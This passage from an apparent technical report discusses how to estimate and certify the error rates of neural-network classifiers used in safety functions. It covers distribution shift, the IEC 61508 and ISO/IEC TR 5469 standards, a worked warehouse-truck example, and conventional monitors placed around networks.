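Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) work out how to test a single channel in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. To measure an error rate near 4% to within 0.1 percentage points on the unsafe side, with 99.9% confidence, a developer would need 367,702 independent images. Peleska and colleagues do not trust this count, because obstacles that look different to people may look alike to the network, so nobody can tell whether the sample has exercised all the relevant parts of the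 network.

They therefore divide the possible images into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can be gradually changed into the other without the network's answer ever changing. The developer then tests batches of random images, each large enough to include every known class. Choosing the batch size resembles working out how many packets a collector must buy to own every picture card in a series. The developer also estimates the probability of images from classes not yet found, and counts all of these images as missed obstacles.

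The example has ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which makes 55 combinations. With three classes for each combination, there are 165 classes of missed obstacles and 165 of false alarms. If misses and false alarms each make up 2% of results, a batch needs 52,617 images on average to include every class. In the simulations, 90,000 images were always enough. Five batches of that size, or 450,000 images, give an upper limit of about 2.1% for the miss rate.

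These inputs are invented because no public collection of railway obstacles existed. The example shows that the method needs only about a fifth more images than the simple count, but not that a real network would pass. The method still needs a representative sample. If the collection contains no fallen trees, testing will not show how the network reacts to them, however many classes the batches cover. Gleirscher and colleagues limit their result to trains running at up to 120 km/h because they found no reliable failure probabilities for camera systems on faster trains.

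### When the inputs change

Every calculation so far assumes that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. A simple bound shows how much depends on this. Let *d* be the share of inputs that one would have to replace to turn the test distribution into the one in use. Then

$$|\text{error rate in use} - \text{error rate in the test}| \le d$$

If 1% of inputs are of a new kind, the error rate can rise by up to one percentage point. That may not matter for a photo album, but with Pai's target of 0.0002, new inputs making up 0.02% of the total could double the error rate. The actual increase depends on how the network handles the new inputs, which the original test did not measure.

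Borg and colleagues' simulated detector mainly missed partly hidden pedestrians. On a street where more parked cars raised the share of partly hidden pedestrians from 0.6% to 5%, it would miss about 1.1% of all pedestrians instead of 0.15%, even if the weather, the camera and the pedestrians themselves stayed the same.

Even this calculation is impossible for an entirely new kind of image. A developer could not have learned from a test on familiar photographs which of Jordan's networks would do best on sketches. A change of population or place can also remove a clue that the network relied on. The network that diagnosed hip fractures partly from hospital routines would presumably do worse in a hospital with different routines.

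Zhao and colleagues calculate how much new testing a self-driving car would need before moving to another city. In their example, a company has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in one city, enough for 95% confidence that its car matches human drivers there, and wants to make the same claim in a second city. The number of extra miles required depends on how sure the assessor is that the second city is no more dangerous for the car than the first.

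| Confidence that the second city is no more dangerous | Further fatality-free miles needed there |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

Even with a doubt of 1%, the company needs more than a quarter as many test miles in the second city as in the first. With a doubt of 20%, it needs more miles than in the first, which seems absurd. This happens because the assessor had a strong prior belief about the car in the first city, but for the second has only a comparison between the two. The same figures apply to a new version of the software, including a retrained network, if the assessor is 99% or 80% sure that it is no worse than the old one.

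A measured error rate may not hold when an attacker chooses the inputs, because it weights each wrong answer by the probability of its input, and the attacker can change that probability. Suppose a network misreads one stop sign in a million, when a sticker happens to cover a certain corner. Someone who discovers this can put the sticker on every stop sign in town, raising the error rate there to 100%. If nobody discovers it, the rate remains one in a million. Tests on ordinary signs cannot determine whether someone will exploit the error, so a failure budget cannot include a natural rate for such attacks. The developer has to assess instead how difficult the attacks are and what would limit the damage. Sabotage of a relay has no natural rate either, but a saboteur has to reach each relay, whereas the same sticker works against every copy of the network.

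### Limiting and watching the conditions of use

A developer can restrict the product to conditions like those in the test, and Pai relies on this. The miss rate stays constant only while the distribution of inputs is stable, so Pai wants a careful description of the operating domain and a statement of how long the distribution should remain valid. Pai would also include abnormal inputs in that description, arguing that a network's fragility usually reflects an inadequate description of the inputs it will receive.

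A restriction can exclude night or snow, but it rarely fixes how often each permitted situation occurs. For example, "dry city streets by day" includes streets with and without parked cars. Under the cell method, only the worst cell's error rate holds for every mixture of permitted situations. For Borg and colleagues' detector, that rate would be at least 22%.

Manufacturers can also monitor the product in use, but when failures are rare, a change in their rate takes a long time to detect. Suppose a system normally misses 0.02% of signs, and the manufacturer reviews every 45,000 encounters. Each review should find about nine misses. If the manufacturer investigates whenever there are 15 or more, about 4% of reviews will raise a false alarm. If the miss rate doubles, a review has a 79% chance of detecting the change, but by then the system will have missed about 18 signs. Misses on single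 images are much more common and would reveal a problem earlier, if someone can identify them.

Checking an error rate in operation requires knowing the correct answer for each decision, which is often missing. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts could find it for their monitor. If the monitor allows a manoeuvre, later recordings usually show whether it was dangerous. If the monitor brakes, analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, and the result depends on their model of how other drivers would have reacted. The records also have to include the conditions and the software version. One of their illustrative sets has 50,000 decisions made by a single version on city streets in dry daylight, at 10 to 15 metres per second.

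A third approach is to check the inputs while the product is running. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a simulated platoon, a line of automated cars that closely follow a car with a human driver. A network reads speed-limit signs, and a program called SafeML compares each image with the training images of the sign the network reported. SafeML measures how much the distributions of red, green and blue values differ, and flags the image if a difference that large would be very unlikely by chance.

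The flag goes into a probabilistic model, along with the car's speed, its distance from the car ahead and the quality of its sensors. Without a flag, a car driving below the speed limit the network had read was most probably "fully safe", even if the network had misread the sign. With a flag, the probability of a critical failure rose from 4% to 54%, and the car switched to a simpler form of cruise control.

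This shows that a warning can change what the car does, but it is weak evidence that SafeML warns at the right times. Arshadizadeh and colleagues list ten cases. SafeML flagged eight, but the network had read the sign correctly in two of those. They also report that SafeML occasionally missed errors. One flagged image was dark and partly covered, and had a narrower range of colour values than the training images. But any single photograph has a narrower range than thousands combined, so SafeML may flag many ordinary images too. The test images came from the same German collection as the training images, so the experiment did not test whether SafeML would detect a change of country or camera.

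For a failure budget, the developer would need to know what share of errors the program catches. Suppose that a network misreads 100 of 100,000 signs, and that the program flags 80 of those errors and 1% of the correct answers. The rate of unflagged errors falls from 0.1% to 0.02%, but the program also raises about 1,000 false alarms. The 80% is itself a measured rate, and it may not hold for the new inputs that the program is supposed to protect against.

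### How hardware compares

Hardware failure rates depend on conditions too. For many electronic parts, engineers estimate the effect of temperature with the Arrhenius equation, which comes from chemistry:

$$\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1} = \exp\left[\frac{E}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_1} - \frac{1}{T_2}\right)\right]$$

Here *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are the failure rates at the absolute temperatures *T*₁ and *T*₂, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *E* is an energy that depends on how the part fails. With a typical *E* of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 80 °C fails about 19 times as often as one at 40 °C. Mechanical parts similarly fail more often under heavier loads, and worn parts fail more often than new ones. A relay's failure rate therefore depends on both the relay and its surroundings, just as an error rate depends on both the network and its inputs. It would be unfair to reject error rates merely because they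 depend on the conditions of use.

Engineers can predict how a change in conditions will affect a relay's failure rate better than they can predict how it will affect a neural network's error rate. Much of the change in a relay's rate comes from a few measurable quantities, and engineers can use a formula or handbook to convert a rate measured at one temperature into the rate at another. Nobody has a comparable formula for converting a network's error rate in Munich into its rate in Mumbai. If familiar situations become more or less common, developers can reweight the error rates they have already measured, but they have to test new situations. Hardware rates also stop holding outside the conditions that engineers planned for, as in Schäbe's example of the railway unit that fails at once under high voltage, but engineers can usually state those limits in volts or degrees.

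Unlike a relay, a frozen network does not wear out, but its error rate can still change as the world around it changes, for instance when electric scooters become common or a country redesigns its road signs. Replacing a worn relay restores the original failure rate. Replacing the network with a new copy would not, because the copy would make the same errors on scooters.

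## What each view permits in certification

Certification here means any formal approval and, as Delseny and colleagues use the word, need not involve an outside authority. A certifier has to decide whether a product may go into service even though its error rate could change when new kinds of scooter appear. The decision depends partly on how the certifier classifies misclassifications and partly on official documents, most of which predate machine learning or are unfinished.

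### The entry on artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software. Its Table A.2 lists techniques for designing a program's architecture and grades each one for each safety integrity level (SIL). In the 2010 edition, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" has the grade NR, or not recommended, at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A developer can still use the technique but has to justify it to the assessor.

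The rest of the table suggests that the entry covers only ways for a system to cope with its own faults, though an assessor could take it to cover any safety function that contains a neural network. Nearby entries include error-detecting codes, independent monitors and retrying after a fault, and the next entry, dynamic reconfiguration, has the same grade. A pedestrian detector, by contrast, performs the safety function itself.

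The standard's description of the technique also suggests that the entry does not apply to such a detector, and Braband and Schäbe quote it in support of that reading. The description covers AI-based systems that forecast and correct faults and support maintenance, using rules that "might be derived directly from the specifications". That sounds like the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s. A trained detector has no such rules, and nobody can write a complete specification from which to derive them.

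Braband and Schäbe therefore have the better argument about the wording. A cautious assessor could still object that AI too unpredictable to correct a fault at SIL 2 is also too unpredictable to decide whether a truck should stop. Under the narrow reading, the table also neither recommends trained detectors nor advises against them, so the developer has no entry to rely on.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards republished, does not settle the dispute. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, that some explicitly forbid it, and that the entry in Table A.2 is under review.

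### The next edition

The IEC circulated a draft of the new part 3 for a vote in February 2025. It registered the final text on 1 June 2026, and the final vote closed on 13 November. The 61508 Association expects the third edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), so the 2010 table still applies.

The IEC's (2026) list of main changes to part 3 does not mention the entry on AI. It does mention new guidance on "data driven systems", but the corresponding annex in the 2025 draft is about programs that engineers configure with application data (for example, a signalling program that reads a station's track layout from a table), not machine learning.

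The draft of part 1 is more informative. It uses three classes of software technology, which the technical report defines roughly as follows.

| Class | Can developers show that the software is safe? |
|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing functional safety standards |
| II | Partly with existing standards, and for the rest with additional methods |
| III | No, because nobody knows of suitable methods |

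One product can contain components of different classes. The program libraries that carry out a network's calculations can be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

According to the IEC's 2025 draft, part 1 will apply to class I software on its own and to class II software in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft gives no such route for class III software, although a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs it. The draft scope of part 3 mentions classes II and III, but how it treats them is unclear. Under these rules, a developer would first have to show that additional methods exist for the classifier. The developer would consider whether its errors are random or systematic only later, when choosing among those methods.

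ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to the technical report, will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. According to the British standards body BSI, a joint group from the international committees for AI and functional safety is writing it. The comment period on the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and the draft still has further stages to pass. If the new IEC 61508 comes out first, it will refer developers of class II software to requirements that are not yet published.

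### Two treatments in one technical report

Until TS 22440 appears, the technical report is the main international guidance on AI in safety functions. It contains no binding requirements, and it supports more than one view of misclassifications.

The technical report's overview of functional safety treats AI mainly as a source of systematic failures. It describes additional attention to systematic capability, the non-numerical grade for software, as "inevitable". A developer who follows this overview would give a certifier records of how the team specified, trained and checked the network.

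According to clause 10.2.5 of the same document, many trained systems are deterministic when they run but have so many possible inputs that engineers usually describe their performance statistically. For a given distribution of inputs, developers can calculate a confidence interval for the maximum error, but not a hard upper limit. The clause then gives a typical way to assess such a system. This method closely follows the 2020 paper by Braband and Schäbe, which the clause cites as reference 24, an example of a comparable analysis.

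| Braband and Schäbe | ISO/IEC TR 5469, clause 10.2.5 |
|---|---|
| Analyse the model | Analyse the AI technology, for example the model |
| Give the AI part of the budget for random failures | No corresponding step |
| Treat the AI as a normal mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour | The same |

The technical report omits the step that distinguishes Braband and Schäbe's proposal. Without it, the procedure fits Littlewood and Strigini's position equally well, since they also use probabilities but regard the failures as systematic. The report does not explain the omission. The committee may have rejected the step or wanted to avoid a dispute about the definitions in IEC 61508.

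The clause supports measuring the network's miss rate but contains no instruction to add it to the hardware's failure rate. The omission matters because each rate can be below the limit for a safety function while their sum exceeds it.

An annex to the technical report provides some further support for numerical targets. IEC 61508 already lists probabilistic testing among its techniques for testing software, and the annex describes it as applicable to AI. Developers would define a target probability, choose a test set to measure the actual probability, and specify its contents systematically. This is close to what Kläs and colleagues propose for stop signs.

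### Aircraft: a number and a grade of rigour

Aircraft engineers use fault trees, diagrams that trace a dangerous event back to the component failures that could cause it. They can combine the probabilities of those failures to check whether the event is rare enough. According to Pai, engineers working on conventional systems set probability targets only for hardware, and assign software a grade of rigour called a development assurance level. The severity of a failure's effects determines both.

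Pai expects regulators to require both for components with machine learning. Some regulatory publications, including a 2024 concept paper by the European regulator EASA, already propose linking numerical safety objectives to a model's measured performance. But the available guidance does not explain how to derive performance requirements from an objective, which metrics to use or which values to accept. Industry committees were still working on their own guidelines when Pai wrote in 2025.

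The assurance level addresses the causes of errors, and the numerical target limits how often they may occur. Using both fits the view that design faults can have a failure probability. A developer would have to show both a careful development process, including training, and an acceptably low miss rate in testing.

The permitted failure probability depends heavily on what the network is for. In Pai's example of "No Entry" signs, the pilot is responsible for seeing the signs, and the system only warns a distracted pilot. Losing the warning therefore counts as a minor failure, which may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours. Over an average four-hour flight, this comes to a probability of 4 × 10⁻³. The fault tree assigns a tenth of that to missed signs.

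If the pilot relied on the system, a missed sign would presumably be more serious. The next grade of severity, "major", allows only one failure in 100,000 flight hours. With everything else unchanged, the target for each sign would fall from 0.0002 to 0.000002, and a test would need about 1.5 million encounters without a failure instead of 15,000. The same network could be acceptable as a warning but practically impossible to approve if the pilot relied on it.

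### Cars: a number inside an argument

ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in cars, also allows for quantitative measures. Its chapter on deriving requirements covers how to limit output insufficiencies and choose metrics and thresholds. A later chapter covers how to evaluate the safety-related performance of the finished system.

The ISO discusses the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments together, in a chapter on assurance arguments, which are structured cases, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. This suggests that a measured error rate is one piece of evidence, alongside reasons why the data are adequate and the requirements complete. That reading is consistent with ISO 21448, whose acceptance criteria need not be numerical.

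Some products have no specific standard for AI. In Britain, according to the IET, a manufacturer with no established standard or code to follow can argue for a product's safety from first principles. The IET recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is large. A developer arguing from first principles has to defend its classification of the errors as random or systematic, because there is no standard to cite for it.

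### One detector under four views

Suppose a company wants approval for a driverless warehouse truck that stops when a camera and a trained detector find someone in its path. People seldom enter the truck's aisles, so the risk assessment sets the target as a probability of failure on demand, at 1%. Hardware failures account for 0.4%, which leaves 0.6%.

In a test with 10,000 independent encounters, the detector misses 30 people, so its miss rate is at most about 0.41%, with 95% confidence. Twenty of the 30 are crouching to pick up dropped goods, and the test includes only 50 crouching people.

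The table shows what each view would require. Entries in italics are inferences from a view's premises, and the others apply proposals from its supporters or the relevant standards.

| | Random failures | Design faults | Design faults with a probability | Functional insufficiencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical target | At most 0.6% of demands | None for the detector, because the SIL sets only the rigour of development | *At most 0.6% of demands* | A limit derived from an acceptance criterion, which may also be qualitative |
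| Evidence required | A representative test with confidence limits, or a justified statistical model | Hazard analysis, checks of the training data and records of development | A representative test, an estimate of use outside the intended conditions, and proof that further risk reduction is impracticable | A search for triggering conditions, and an argument that the assumptions hold in use |
| Credit for redundancy | *Multiply the miss rates if the channels err independently* | A second detector with different training data, *but no numerical credit* | *Use the measured rate of joint misses* | Count a second sensor as a safeguard *if it works under the triggering condition* |
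| Response to an error in service | *Count it, and act if the rate exceeds the target* | Look for the cause and change the design | *Estimate the rate again*, and correct the fault if practicable | Evaluate the risk, choose a countermeasure, and retrain and reapprove if needed |
| Approval refused | *The confidence limit exceeds 0.6%, or the test is not representative* | *A known fault remains that redesign could remove* | *The target is missed, or a practicable correction has not been made* | *A known dangerous situation has no countermeasure, or the acceptance criterion is missed* |

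A certifier who considers the misses random could approve the truck, because hardware and detector together fail on at most 0.81% of demands, which is below the limit. This holds even though the detector misses 40% of crouching people. Braband and Schäbe might ask for more, since they want errors weighted by importance, but the budget would not require it.

If the certifier considers the misses design faults, the crouching people are a reason to refuse, like the wheelchair users in the earlier example.

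A certifier who accepts failure probabilities for design faults would agree that the detector meets its target. But pictures of crouching staff are easy to stage in a warehouse, so a correction is probably practicable. The company would have to collect the pictures, retrain the detector and repeat the test with 10,000 new encounters.

If the misses are functional insufficiencies, the company has more ways to respond. Crouching is then a triggering condition, which the company could address by retraining the detector, mounting a second sensor near the floor, or requiring staff to switch off the truck before they pick anything up. If everyone obeyed that rule, only the other 9,950 encounters would remain, and the detector missed ten of those, or 0.1%.

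However, treating misses as design faults is not always stricter. Suppose another company's detector misses 80 of the 10,000 people. Nobody can find anything these people have in common, and copies trained with different random seeds miss different people. Together with the hardware, this detector fails on about 1.2% of demands, so the certifier would have to refuse it under both of the views that set a target of 0.6%.

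If the misses are design faults with no assigned failure rate, a certifier has much less clear grounds for refusing the detector. The developer has no identifiable fault to correct, and the SIL sets no failure rate for software. A certifier satisfied with the development process might approve a detector that misses more than twice as many people as the first one. Salay and colleagues would avoid this by requiring safeguards around the network, but their reason would be its error rate, which calling the misses design faults does not by itself limit.

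The treatment of redundancy can also change the decision. Suppose the first company adds a laser scanner at waist height. The scanner misses 100 of the 10,000 people, including all 50 who are crouching. Multiplying the detector's 0.3% miss rate by the scanner's 1% gives a joint miss rate of 0.003%. But the detector and scanner both miss 20 of the crouching people, so the actual joint miss rate in the test is at least 0.2%, about 67 times as high.

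The technical report recommends making redundant channels as different as possible, for example with different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. It also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common cause of failure. The scanner in this example differs from the camera in almost every respect, yet both fail on people who are crouching, so the simulation would have to include crouching people to reveal the shared failure.

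### A monitor that carries the safety claim

A developer can avoid most of this dispute by giving the safety function to a conventional checking system instead of the network, as Braband and Schäbe recommend for the time being. For example, the network could steer a truck while a laser scanner near the floor cuts the power whenever anything comes too close. Certifiers know how to assess the scanner's random hardware failures and its ordinary software.

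The technical report describes several versions of this design. A monitor can switch to a back-up controller or cut the power when the network's behaviour looks unsafe. A limiter, sometimes called a safety cage, can restrict the network's commands to a safe range, for example by capping the speed. The planned scope of TS 22440 also includes conventional safety functions that protect people from a system with AI.

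The technical report also grades AI by its role. At level A1, the AI can make automated decisions within the safety-related system. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often a safety system has to act. At level D, it has no effect on the safety function because engineers have separated the two. For class III technology, the report's example table includes a route only at level D.

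The certifier can calculate the risk from a steering network with a scanner behind it without knowing how often the network steers towards someone, even though the scanner has to act each time, which would seem to put the network at level C. Suppose the scanner has 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, within the band for SIL 2. In the worst case, people cross the aisle many times a day and the network never avoids them.

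While the scanner works, it stops the truck every time. When it fails, the truck soon hits someone, and the company repairs the scanner. The truck therefore hits someone at most once in two million hours, or about 228 years of continuous operation. This calculation doesn't use the network's error rate, so nobody has to decide whether the network's errors are random.

The calculated collision rate is lower if the certifier counts on the network to avoid people. Suppose the network avoids them well enough that the scanner has to act only once in ten years, and technicians test the scanner once a year. The average probability that the scanner has already failed is half of 8,760 × 5 × 10⁻⁷, or about 0.0022. A collision then occurs about once in 4,600 years, a twentieth of the earlier rate. But this result depends on the network's error rate, so the certifier again has to decide what evidence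 could support that error rate.

A simple monitor works only if a simple measurement can detect the danger. A warehouse truck can stop for every obstacle because a needless stop only wastes time, but needless braking on a road is dangerous. Borg and colleagues identified two types of hazard for their emergency braking system: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking" when no collision is imminent. They set requirements for the network to guard against both.

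A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 15 metres to stop, assuming a delay of 0.2 seconds and hard braking at 8 metres per second squared. A monitor without machine learning could brake for every object within that distance, but it would also brake for a drifting plastic bag. At 100 km/h, the distance is about 54 metres, and many more harmless objects would trigger the brakes. A more selective monitor would have to tell people from bags, which is the task the developer already gave to a network.

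The technical report describes a similar problem with limiters. If the limits are too simple and too tight, the whole system behaves like the limiter, and the AI no longer provides any benefit. The monitor must also act while the system can still reach a safe state. Cutting the power is safe for a slow truck, but a car on a motorway cannot safely stop in its lane, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

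For such cases, developers may use a second network as the monitor. They then have to show that it is sufficiently independent of the first, and the certifier has to classify the errors of both networks. The first network's own confidence is a poor substitute for a monitor because, according to the technical report, classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

A person can also act as the monitor. Braband and Schäbe expect an assistance system will normally need no SIL if a human can always override it, and Pai's lenient target for missed signs likewise relies on the pilot. Both assume the person will notice the error in time, but the safety driver in Tempe did not.
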